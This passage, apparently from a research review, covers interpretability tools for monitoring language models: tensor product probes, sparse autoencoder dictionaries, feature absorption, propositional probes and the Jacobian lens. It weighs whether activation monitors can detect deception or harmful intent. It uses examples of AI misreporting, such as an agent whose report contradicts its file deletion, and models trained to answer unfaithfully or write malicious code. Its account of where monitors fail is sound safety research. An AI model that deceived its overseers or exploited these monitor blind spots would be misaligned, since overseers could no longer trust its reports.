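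| EmbeddingGemma | Object | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Subject | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Object | 99.9% | 98.3% |

Sparse autoencoders built from the fits, with one entry for each word in each role, reproduced 96% of the variation in the activations on average, slightly less than trained autoencoders did.

Both kinds of probe were inaccurate on some of the recurrent networks. For the GRU that reversed sequences, the trained probe identified the first number 58.7% of the time and the constructed probe 57.3%. The network reversed every sequence correctly, so the activation contained the number in a form that its nonlinear decoder could read but a linear probe often couldn't.

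To connect the formula with language models' behaviour, Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "linguist". Copying activations between this prompt and one about an actor can change the answer. They repeated the experiment using the formula to calculate the difference between the two activations. Across all layers and token positions, the effects of the copied and calculated activations had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in each of the three models.

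This shows that the calculated differences affect behaviour, but not that the model builds them by a rule. In the early layers, the swap works at the word "linguist", before the model has processed the rest of the sentence. A separate, unrelated vector for each occupation would work just as well there.

### Why a close fit is not enough

A close fit on new sentences is evidence against a separate code for every whole sentence, but each word–role pair could still have a holistic code. In the sentence experiments, the 82 words had vectors of at least 128 numbers, and the three roles had vectors of four. This leaves enough room for the outer products of all 159 word–role pairs in the data to be linearly independent, and if they are, W can map each one to any vector. The formula would then fit equally well if the network had one direction for "actor as subject" and an unrelated one for "actor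 as object".

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) examines a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and represented the board in its activations. Ordinary linear probes can read the state of all 64 squares with 99% accuracy, using a separate direction for each of the three possible states of each square. A probe with one vector for each square and one for each state was equally accurate with just over half as many parameters.

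Lee and colleagues then made artificial activations by giving every combination of square and state its own random vector and adding these vectors up. The tensor product probe also read these activations with 99% accuracy, although they contained no shared code for squares or states. But in the vectors learned from the real network, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours were also its neighbours on the board, far more than for the artificial activations. They conclude that the network's directions can be factored into shared parts, but don't claim that the network itself represents the board as a tensor product.

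A good fit also doesn't show which binding scheme a network uses, because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, circular convolution and the other major vector symbolic schemes are all special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. A monitor's designer would still want to know which scheme the network uses, because the compressed schemes become noisier as the number of bindings grows.

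### Word and role pairs withheld from the fit

A stronger test is to withhold some role and filler pairs while fitting the formula, then check whether it predicts their activations. If the network binds roles to fillers by a rule, the formula can predict the activations for "referee as subject" from those for "referee as object" and for other subjects. The prediction would fail if the network used an unrelated direction for "referee as subject", because sentences without that pair contain no information about that direction.

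Zhang and McCoy did this with the number sequences by withholding one number at each of the six positions. They then tested the formula on 5,000 sequences that each contained at least one withheld pair.

| Task | Network | Correct with familiar pairs | Correct with withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | RNN | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Copy | LSTM | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Copy | GRU | 99.9% | 82.3% |
| Reverse | RNN | 100.0% | 100.0% |
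| Reverse | LSTM | 99.9% | 94.6% |
| Reverse | GRU | 100.0% | 91.0% |

The average with withheld pairs was 94.0%, and R² averaged 0.929. The paper's text reports LSTM and GRU results above 90%, but the GRU that copied sequences did not exceed 90%.

For sentences, Zhang and McCoy withheld seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects. R² averaged 0.951 on sentences with withheld pairs of occupation and role, compared with 0.973 on the rest, and the lowest figure for any model was 0.935. These results are limited evidence that the formula works for unseen pairs, because 4,900 of the 5,145 sentences with withheld pairs contained only one. R² could also stay high if "referee" contributed much the same vector in both roles, and they don't compare the formula with one that ignores roles. They tested only embedding models and did not build a probe for a withheld pair, which a monitor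 for an unseen compound would need.

McCoy and colleagues ran a harder version that included language models. They noticed that a formula can place a single withheld item by elimination, because only one item and one position are left. The items from n withheld pairs can be arranged in n! ways, so guessing succeeds 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three pairs. The same problem affects the number sequences above. If the test sequences were a random sample of those with withheld pairs, about seven in eight would have only one withheld pair.

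In all seven language models, the formula did substantially better than this baseline on activations at the full stop after a list or a two-clause sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B, it also did so on five of six tasks involving logic, code and grammar, but not on arithmetic. As a check, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to networks whose codes they already knew. The formula generalised when the network bound fillers to roles by a rule and failed when it didn't.

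These results are the best evidence so far that an operator could assemble a detector for a compound missing from the monitor's training data. But the researchers withheld the pairs only from the data used to fit the formula, and most of the pairs had probably appeared many times in the language models' own training data. McCoy and colleagues note that neural networks often handle new combinations badly, and suggest that a network may develop compositional codes only for combinations it was trained on. If so, an operator could calculate a probe for an unlabelled compound that was in the network's training data, but a compound new to the network might not have the code that the formula predicts.

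### Binding in CLIP

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, shows what can happen when a code doesn't generalise. It turns the image and the caption into separate vectors and measures how similar they are. Lewis and colleagues' *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, first circulated in 2022, found that CLIP performed poorly at matching properties to objects when an image contained several objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that the failure occurs when CLIP compares the image vector with the caption vector. A trained probe can recover the pairings from either vector alone.

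*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) offers an explanation. CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of two object vectors. In one dataset, the sum explained up to 92% of the variation for captions and 84% for images. The researchers then subtracted the average vector for each property, such as a colour or a shape. Probes could no longer read the properties, but they could still identify the objects with 99% accuracy from captions and 85% from images. An object's vector therefore contains information beyond the sum of its property vectors.

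They then trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects' properties, and tested them on objects missing from the training data. The predicted vectors usually contained the right properties. But for images, they had the right combinations at most 20% of the time, and a formula that multiplied property vectors scored close to zero. So CLIP seems to have a largely holistic code for objects. Uselis and colleagues think its image and caption encoders each learned their own codes for particular combinations, so the two encoders' codes don't match for new combinations.

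CLIP also shows that a high R² proves little about binding. A sum of properties accounted for up to 84% of the variation in its caption vectors, even though such a sum can't record which property belongs to which object.

The failure doesn't seem to be inherent in models of this kind. Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, and with enough training data the models identified new objects almost perfectly. With 400 possible objects, the training data had to include about half of them. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training rose from 30% to 40%. The models that generalised best were also those whose codes were best predicted by a product of property vectors. Whether a network binds by a rule may therefore depend on how many combinations its training data included. A language model's training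 data include most nouns as both subjects and objects, but may include far fewer combinations of intent and context.

### Decoding activations into a vector symbolic code

Instead of fitting a formula to the activations, it is possible to translate them into a code whose structure is already known. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 numbers, each 1 or −1. To bind two concepts, they multiplied the vectors number by number. Multiplying the result by one of the two vectors again recovers the other. They trained a neural network with at least 55 million parameters to turn a language model's activations on an incomplete analogy, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", into the code

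sign(Denmark⊙krone + Mexico⊙peso)

where ⊙ is this multiplication and sign turns the sums back into 1s and −1s. Multiplying the code by the vector for Mexico should then give a noisy copy of "peso".

Across six language models, the probe ranked the missing word in an analogy first 83% of the time on average. In nearly half of the analogies, the right word was not among Llama 4 Scout's five most likely next words, yet the probe recovered both the word and its partner in 70% of these cases. The probe did much worse on mathematical analogies, finding no concept in about 90% of them for the two models examined in detail.

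These results are weak evidence of how the language models bind concepts. The researchers supplied the binding in the training targets, and a large nonlinear network could learn to produce "Mexico⊙peso" whenever it recognised Mexico and the topic of currencies. The test analogies had a form that the network had not seen in training, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", but used the same pairs of words. The researchers also chose which concept to unbind by comparing the results with the words in the prompt and the correct answer, and a monitor wouldn't have that answer. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their main method can't test whether the language model uses the structure, because it translates only from activations to codes.

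### Attention as a form of binding

Some researchers see binding in the transformer's design itself. An attention layer compares a query vector q with a key vector kᵢ for each earlier token, and uses the results to weight the tokens' value vectors vᵢ. Without the softmax step, which normalises the weights and favours the largest, the output is

sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ = (sum of vᵢ⊗kᵢ)q

The right-hand side is a tensor product with the values as fillers and the keys as roles, and the query unbinds it. With softmax the correspondence is only approximate, so Dhayalkar's *Attention as Binding* describes attention as a soft version of the operation.

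This is an interpretation of attention, not a measurement of what a model has learned. The equation holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network with random keys, so it can't establish that a trained model has a key for "deceiver" or pairs that key with the right entity's value. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the resulting activations have the structure of tensor products, not that networks compute tensor products, and they leave open how networks produce that structure.

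### Roles outside fixed templates

In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word, so the fit can't distinguish "subject" from "second word". A monitor has to distinguish them, because in "the user was deceived by the model", the second word is "user" but the deceiver is the model.

McCoy and colleagues used sentences with varied grammar, including passives, to separate word position from grammatical role. At the full stop, roles based on word position fitted the activations considerably better than roles based on grammar. A monitor built from those activations could end up detecting who comes first in the sentence. But when GPT-OSS-20B had to do something with the sentence, such as turn it into a question, roles specific to the task, including grammatical ones, fitted best. For this result, the researchers had to assume that each token also carried information about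 all the earlier ones.

They could also use this fit to edit the model's activations. Given "the economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, they could make the model respond as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Editing the activations at a word was nearly enough to replace that word, but moving a word to a different role generally required editing other tokens too. A monitor that reads a single token may therefore detect which entity is there but miss part of the information about its role.

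Intent and context are harder to put into this form than occupations and grammatical roles. The researchers supplied the fillers and roles themselves, for tasks that a simple program could solve, but there is no agreed list of roles that would fit "claims to be authorised" or "wants to harm the target". McCoy and colleagues describe a 2020 version of the method that finds roles without human help, but its developers tested it on recurrent networks performing an artificial task. The researchers' formula also treats every pair as fully present or fully absent, whereas evidence of bad intent comes in degrees and may be spread over a long conversation.

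## Dictionary-learning studies of parts and compounds

McCoy and colleagues had to choose fillers and roles before they could fit a formula to a language model's activations. Dictionary learning doesn't require this choice. A sparse autoencoder learns directions from activations on ordinary text, and researchers interpret each dictionary entry, or unit, by reading the texts that activate it. Some units seem to stand for simple parts and others for compounds. A compound unit could mean that the network has a holistic code for the compound, but the autoencoder's training also encourages merging parts that the network represents separately.

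### Why training favours compounds

An autoencoder weights each unit's direction by a strength f, which is zero for most units. In the standard version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x is the activation and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises active units, and λ sets the balance between them. The directions have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by combining long directions with small strengths.

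Suppose that "harmful" and "medical" have perpendicular directions in the network, and that a token has both properties at strength 1.

| Units in the dictionary | Active units | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for "harmful", one for "medical" | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One for the pair, halfway between the two directions | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the pair unit lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ each time the pair occurs. Some autoencoders instead penalise or limit the number of active units, in which case the pair unit requires one active unit rather than two.

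If the parts also occur separately, the dictionary still needs units for them, so a unit for the pair is an extra one. The extra unit is worthwhile if the pair is frequent, especially in a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six units, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, although the network has no direction for "blue square".

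By 2023, researchers had found units that depended on context, including one for prepositions in scientific text. They had also seen feature splitting, in which a unit from a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues recount a case in which a unit for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became separate units for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. These observations fit both explanations, because a larger dictionary has room for real features that the smaller one missed and for combinations that only reduce the penalty.

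*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Toy models with known parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) used a tiny network that compressed four known features into two dimensions. Every input contained one of two "x" features and one of two "y" features, much like a colour and a shape. The network represented the two x features as opposite directions along one axis and the two y features as opposite directions along the other.

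When both features in an input had the same strength, autoencoders trained on the network's activations mostly learned the pairs. Only one of five runs found any individual feature. A commenter objected that equal strengths put every activation on a diagonal, so the pairs were the natural features of these data, and Anders agreed.

The second experiment is harder to dismiss because the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, yet the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly. The penalty can explain this. For strengths a and b, the penalty is a + b with units for the parts and √2 times the larger strength with units for the pairs. With λ = 1, the average penalty is 1 for the parts and 0.94 for the pairs.

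The researchers then changed the inputs so that 75% contained only one feature. The training objective should now favor units for the parts, which have an average penalty of 0.63, against 0.77 for the pairs. The autoencoders found the parts more often, but not reliably. Spurious compounds can therefore arise when training fails to find the best solution, as well as from the objective itself. Another commenter suspected that training failed because the model was so small, in which case the problem may matter less in a real language model.

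### General units with gaps

When one feature implies another, merging them requires no extra dictionary unit. Suppose every request to make a nerve agent is harmful. If the dictionary has one unit for "harmful" and another for "nerve agent", both must be active for such a request. The autoencoder can reduce the sparsity penalty by adding the harmful direction to the "nerve agent" unit and leaving the "harmful" unit inactive. The reconstruction is still exact, but the "harmful" unit no longer activates for every harmful request.

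Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss in a simple case. They also produced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only alongside a more general one, the unit for the general feature became inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

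The researchers looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. One dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had a unit that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and a linear probe could detect its first letter. A unit for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had only a small component along the probe's direction for S (a cosine of 0.12), but the unit was so strongly active that it contributed about as much along that direction as the "starts with S" unit normally did. When the researchers removed this component, the "short" unit no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

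Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active units. No Gemma dictionary had first-letter units as accurate as linear probes. The researchers think they underestimated the problem, because they counted only cases in which the main unit was completely inactive and one other unit clearly replaced it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also measures partial absorption and cases in which several units replace the main one.

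Ordinary splitting is a less serious problem for a monitor than absorption. If one unit is active on words that begin with a capital L and another on words that begin with a lowercase l, an operator can watch both. With absorption, a single unit works on nearly every example, so the operator has no obvious reason to look for the exceptions.

### Taking units apart

If large dictionaries merge parts, their units should split into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the unit directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 units. The second dictionary had 2,304 finer units and reconstructed each original unit from an average of four of them. It split a unit for Albert Einstein into finer units, including ones for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

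In a test of these decompositions, a language model read descriptions of a unit's parts and tried to pick the original unit from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 units, compared with 20% for guessing. The finer units also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, as we would expect if large dictionaries combine the units of small ones.

However, the second dictionary explained only 55% of the variation in the unit directions, so the Einstein unit may contain much more than a sum of science, fame and Germany. The second autoencoder also has a sparsity penalty, so its finer units could be compounds too. The decomposition is good evidence that many units aren't basic, but weaker evidence that the network builds its code for Einstein from those three parts.

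Larger dictionaries also capture some information that smaller ones miss, so they are not just recombinations of the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues inserted units from a 1,536-unit dictionary into one with 768 units. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated existing units, while others improved it. For example, a unit for the phrase "make sure" had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, which reconstructed activations less accurately when that unit was active. The researchers concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features.

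The training method also affects which units appear. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a penalty on units that a second autoencoder can easily decompose. The penalty produced units that were less often active together and easier to describe, but it raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Zhang and McCoy constructed dictionaries with one unit for each word in each role, and these reconstructed almost as accurately as trained ones, so accurate reconstruction does not show how the network encodes concepts.

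### Features that need several directions

Some features may have no single direction for a dictionary to find. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates separates it into two components that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so a feature made up of the two is reducible. A position on a circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits the other, so when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

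They searched for such features by grouping dictionary units with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group's plot showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and other plots showed the same pattern for months and for the years of the twentieth century.

They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the models use the circle.

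The sparsity penalty favors dividing such a circle into many units. If a dictionary has only two perpendicular units, the penalty for a point halfway between them on a circle of radius 1 is 1.41λ. Adding a unit that points straight at it lowers the penalty to λ. Separate units for Monday and Tuesday could therefore be pieces of one feature, in which case neither "part" nor "compound" would describe them correctly.

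Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. It isn't safe to assume that harm or intent has this form. If either did, a monitor watching a single unit would cover only part of the feature.

### Whether the effects of units add up

The evidence so far suggests that the units are rather arbitrary. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, October 2026) tested this by measuring how units affect a model's behaviour. If the units are separable parts, removing several together should have roughly the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

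For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active units at one layer and token position. They removed the contributions of subsets of these units, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and let the model finish its computation. They then measured, for example, how strongly the model preferred the correct form of a verb. There are 65,536 possible subsets, so they sampled 384, using 256 to fit two formulas and the other 128 to test them. The simpler formula gave each unit a fixed effect and added up the effects of the units that remained. The other formula also had a term for every pair of units.

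Their main measure is the share of the variation in behaviour that the simpler, additive formula fails to predict. Suppose a behaviour occurs only when two particular units are both present. The four combinations of absent and present units give 0, 0, 0 and 1, while the best additive formula predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The unexplained share is one third, so the additive formula explains two thirds of the variation even when the behaviour is a pure AND. For an exclusive-or, the unexplained share would be 1.

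The main experiments covered six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, with 1,000 prompts for each combination of model and behaviour. The behaviours included copying a name, recalling a fact and identifying the recipient in a sentence. The units' separate effects predicted most of the change in behaviour, with a median unexplained share ranging from 0.015 to 0.082. Even when the unexplained share is low, there may still be a few strong interactions among many weak ones.

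Ma and colleagues also checked whether any set of directions would do as well. They replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same total.

| Model and behaviour | Unexplained share, dictionary units | Unexplained share, random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma, recalling facts | 0.056 | 0.094 |
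| Gemma, identifying the recipient | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

The dictionary units had the lower median in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, although the difference was sometimes tiny. This is the best evidence here that units are more than artefacts of training. It doesn't show that they are basic parts, because the effect of a unit for a whole compound could also add neatly to the effects of other units.

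Adding the pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations tested, but only slightly. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from 0.978 to 0.996.

They mattered more in two other settings. The first was early layers, where the unexplained share was between 0.11 and 0.32. This share usually fell in later layers. The random mixtures showed a similar fall, so part of the reason is that less computation remains after a late layer. The second setting was combinations of 16 published steering directions, each added to Llama at a different layer. When the researchers measured Llama's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions, the additive formula left 64% of the variation unexplained and the formula with pairs left 39%.

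None of the behaviours concerned safety. A monitor also depends on the right unit being active, and the method can't show whether it is, because it starts from units that are already active.

### Whether units stay active when concepts combine

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, August 2026) tested how the set of active units changes when a phrase becomes more specific. If units stand for parts, "yellow shovel" should activate the units for "shovel" plus some for "yellow".

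The researchers wrote 200 series of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding as many as five adjectives. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which units were active at the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the units active for the bare noun were no longer active once adjectives were added. This share increased with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. The general pattern was similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and across several kinds of dictionary.

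The Gemma dictionaries don't fix the number of units that can be active on each input, so their losses can't be explained by new units having to displace old ones, as they must in dictionaries that do. Autoencoders can in principle preserve units. When Bolik and colleagues trained them on artificial activations made by adding known features, the units for two features together were mostly the same as the units for each feature alone. The overlap was usually between 0.8 and 1 in the basic experiments, but much lower in larger experiments when the dictionary was too small.

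Absorption, in which a unit for yellow shovels replaces the one for shovels, doesn't seem to explain the losses, since they were much the same in dictionaries designed to reduce it. Interference between directions that aren't quite perpendicular also seems too weak to explain them.

In the middle of the network, about 60% of the lost units had been active at some earlier layer while the model read the same phrase. At the layer where they disappeared, most of these units had an input close to zero at the noun, not a strongly negative one, so they had faded without being actively suppressed. A monitor that reads several layers might therefore catch some concepts that a single-layer monitor misses, though many lost units had never been active earlier.

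The 20% to 60% loss may overstate how often a unit for harm would fail, because the count treats weak and strong units alike and a monitor would normally use a strong one. The lost units were also slightly harder to interpret than those that stayed active, so an operator might be less likely to choose them. However, the study did not test contexts such as fiction or an authorised investigation, which change a request much more than an adjective such as "yellow" changes the meaning of a noun.

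### Watching a list of units

An operator could build a monitor by choosing units that seem to represent harm or deception and raising an alarm when one is active. This works only if the dictionary has a suitable unit. A unit for a pair of concepts reduces the training loss only when the pair occurs, so a rare compound may have no unit of its own, even if it is the one the operator most wants to catch. Wattenberg and Viégas make a similar prediction in their "dark matter" argument about compounds that the network does represent separately.

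The operator could instead require several units to be active together. A dictionary with 16,384 units has about 134 million pairs, so there are far more possible detectors than with single units. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when units of the standard kind can separate a concept from everything else. A single unit can do so only if a flat boundary can. Several units together can do so if no other case lies between examples of the concept.

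In the example of the AI agent whose report and actions may disagree about whether it deleted a file, the disagreements are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the agreements are (0, 0) and (1, 1). One unit can't separate disagreement from agreement, but two can. If one is active when the coordinates add up to more than 0.5 and the other when they add up to less than 1.5, both are active only when the report and actions disagree. No such combination would work if an honest agent could produce (0.5, 0.5), because that point is midway between the two disagreements. The result also concerns units that could exist, and training may not produce them.

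Absorption is a particular problem for combinations of concepts. Suppose the dictionary has units for "harmful", "medical" and "harmful medical", and the third has absorbed the other two. A rule that requires both the "harmful" and "medical" units to be active will then miss the harmful medical requests it was meant to catch.

The reconstruction still contains the information, because the pair unit contributes to it along the harmful direction. In the comparison above, the pair unit has a strength of 1.41 and a cosine of 0.71 with "harmful", so it contributes 1 along that direction, as a separate unit would. A monitor can recover the score by adding up the contributions of all units along the harmful direction. But this is the same as applying a linear probe to the reconstruction, and the operator could avoid the reconstruction error by applying the probe to the original activation instead.

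A compound unit in a dictionary may be a good detector even if it exists only because of the sparsity penalty. But the operator can't infer from the unit that the network treats the compound as a whole, or expect to find the same unit in another dictionary for the same network. After retraining the dictionary, the operator would have to choose the units again and test them on examples of the compound in each context where the alarm has to work.

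## Tests of monitors that must tell who does what to whom

A monitor that tracks dictionary units produces a list of active concepts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that such a list is not enough for understanding an AI system. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An interpreter needs propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false.

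A detector for "not" would separate these two instructions only because they are so short. "Kill the process, don't kill the humans" and "kill the humans, don't kill the process" contain the same concepts, including the negation, so the detector could not tell them apart.

Chalmers adds that an interpreter must also know the system's attitude to each proposition, such as belief or desire. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Likewise, a monitor may detect that a model is representing "the model deceives the user" without showing whether the model is planning the deception, predicting it or reading about it in a novel. Chalmers doesn't think AI systems need minds to have such attitudes, since even a thermostat has a target temperature.

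The paper's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important propositions and its attitudes to them. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, and the goal of making that move.

Existing methods are far from this. An ordinary probe covers one proposition and needs training examples known to be true or false, and it isn't obvious how to extend it from beliefs to goals. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but Chalmers thinks no autoencoder's dictionary could have a unit for every proposition. One suggestion in the paper is to combine dictionary units with a method that finds which concepts belong together.

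### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a monitor that outputs whole statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse." The monitor relies on binding identifiers, the tags that a model seems to attach to both a name and its attributes.

Each test text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, so there were six facts to recover. Four linear probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, read the activation of the model, Tulu-2-13b, at every token. Each probe has one direction for each value it can detect. It outputs the value whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation, or nothing if all the inner products are below a threshold. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the probes detect two names and two countries.

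The monitor then has to join them. For each country, occupation or food, it picks the name with the highest binding similarity:

d(s, t) = hₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ hₜ

Here hₛ and hₜ are the activations at the two tokens, the columns of U are 50 directions that span the "binding subspace", and S weights those directions. The formula compares the two tokens, which a linear probe can't do.

To find the subspace, Feng and colleagues took texts about two people and erased the links between names and attributes by moving the two names' identifiers to their midpoint and doing the same for the two attributes. This reduced the model to chance, with a probability of about 0.5 for the right answer. They then looked for small changes x to the names and y to the attributes that would together restore the right answer. If F(x, y) is the probability of that answer, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect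 to x and y shows which directions work together, and the 50 strongest form the subspace.

This method finds directions that the model responds to, including some that the original texts didn't use. When the researchers swapped two people's activations within the subspace, the model swapped their attributes. This also worked for the third person in a text, even though they had derived the subspace from texts about only two people. A subspace trained directly to swap the first two people failed to swap the second and third.

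The researchers fitted the monitor to simple template sentences, then tested it on short stories and their Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each fact.

| Text | All six facts right: monitor | All six facts right: asking the model | Overlap: monitor | Overlap: asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
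| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The overlap is the number of statements that appear in both the monitor's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. A monitor that recognised every word but gave all the attributes to one person would get three statements right and three wrong. The two lists would then share three of nine different statements, an overlap of 0.33. Feng and colleagues got 0.29 to 0.33 when they replaced the binding subspace with a random one, so the rise to 0.90 on stories is due to binding. On Spanish stories, many errors happened before the binding step. For example, the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the texts.

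#### When the model's answers contradict the text

Feng and colleagues also tested three conditions in which the model tends to answer unfaithfully: misleading instructions in the input, extra training that taught it to answer some questions wrongly, and gender stereotypes.

Misleading instructions reduced the overlap for the model's own answers to about 0.5 but hardly affected the monitor. After the extra training, the model's answers scored 0, while the monitor's score fell from 0.78 to 0.68. The training therefore changed what the model said far more than what the monitor could read, although the monitor now got all six facts right in only 9% of texts. In the stereotype tests, the monitor was also biased, but less than the model's answers were. Some of the bias therefore seems to arise when the model links a person's gender to an occupation, before it answers any question.

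A monitor like this could flag an answer that contradicts what the model has read. Detecting a plan is harder because every fact in these tests was in the text, where another model could have found it without the activations.

The tests also don't require the monitor to identify roles, because it can infer the relation from the kind of word. A country, for example, can only be where someone lives. In "the model deceives the user", both participants are the same kind of thing, so this method wouldn't show who deceives whom. Binding similarity is also symmetric (d(s, t) = d(t, s)), so even a monitor that grouped "model", "deceives" and "user" perfectly couldn't identify the deceiver. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of roles to future work. They also warn that their method may be too noisy for texts about more than two people, because the similarity did not clearly separate the second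 person from the third.

### The Jacobian lens

Propositional probes work only for words and relations that someone chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which covers every token in a model's vocabulary. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

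A small change to an activation at one layer affects the final layer's activations at the same token and all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, to a first approximation. Gurnee and colleagues average it over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_t is the activation at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at token t′. They multiply an activation by J, normalise the result, and apply the matrix that the model uses to convert final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the words that an activation would promote in many contexts.

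In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens ranked "orange" first at several layers, although the word did not appear in the output. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". An operator would want to see such words before the model acts.

The lens gives each token a direction in activation space, but only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. An activation's "J-space" component is its best approximation by a positive sum of a few lens directions. For representations of individual concepts, this component typically accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet it has most of the influence on what the model reports. When the researchers tried to replace one sport or animal with another in the model's activations, the replacement was among the model's five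 most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed the J-space component, and in 5% when they changed the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their readout is a bag of concepts. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how they are related. They think the model may well organise the concepts into relations and roles that the readout doesn't show.

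A list of words loses the roles, but the J-space component behind it might keep them. The strengths of the lens directions could differ consistently between "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model", and a trained probe could use that difference to tell the two apart.

### Roles inside and outside the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last was trained to follow instructions. They wrote 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. Across each group of four sentences, the same person appeared in both roles and both positions, for instance through use of the passive, so a probe couldn't succeed from word order alone.

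The probes had to decide whether a given person was the agent, who acts, or the patient, who is acted on. They read the activation about three quarters of the way through each network. These are the accuracies at the end of the sentence for pairs of people that were in the training data:

| Model | Full residual stream | Stream without its J-space component | Random subspace of equal rank | J-space component |
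|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
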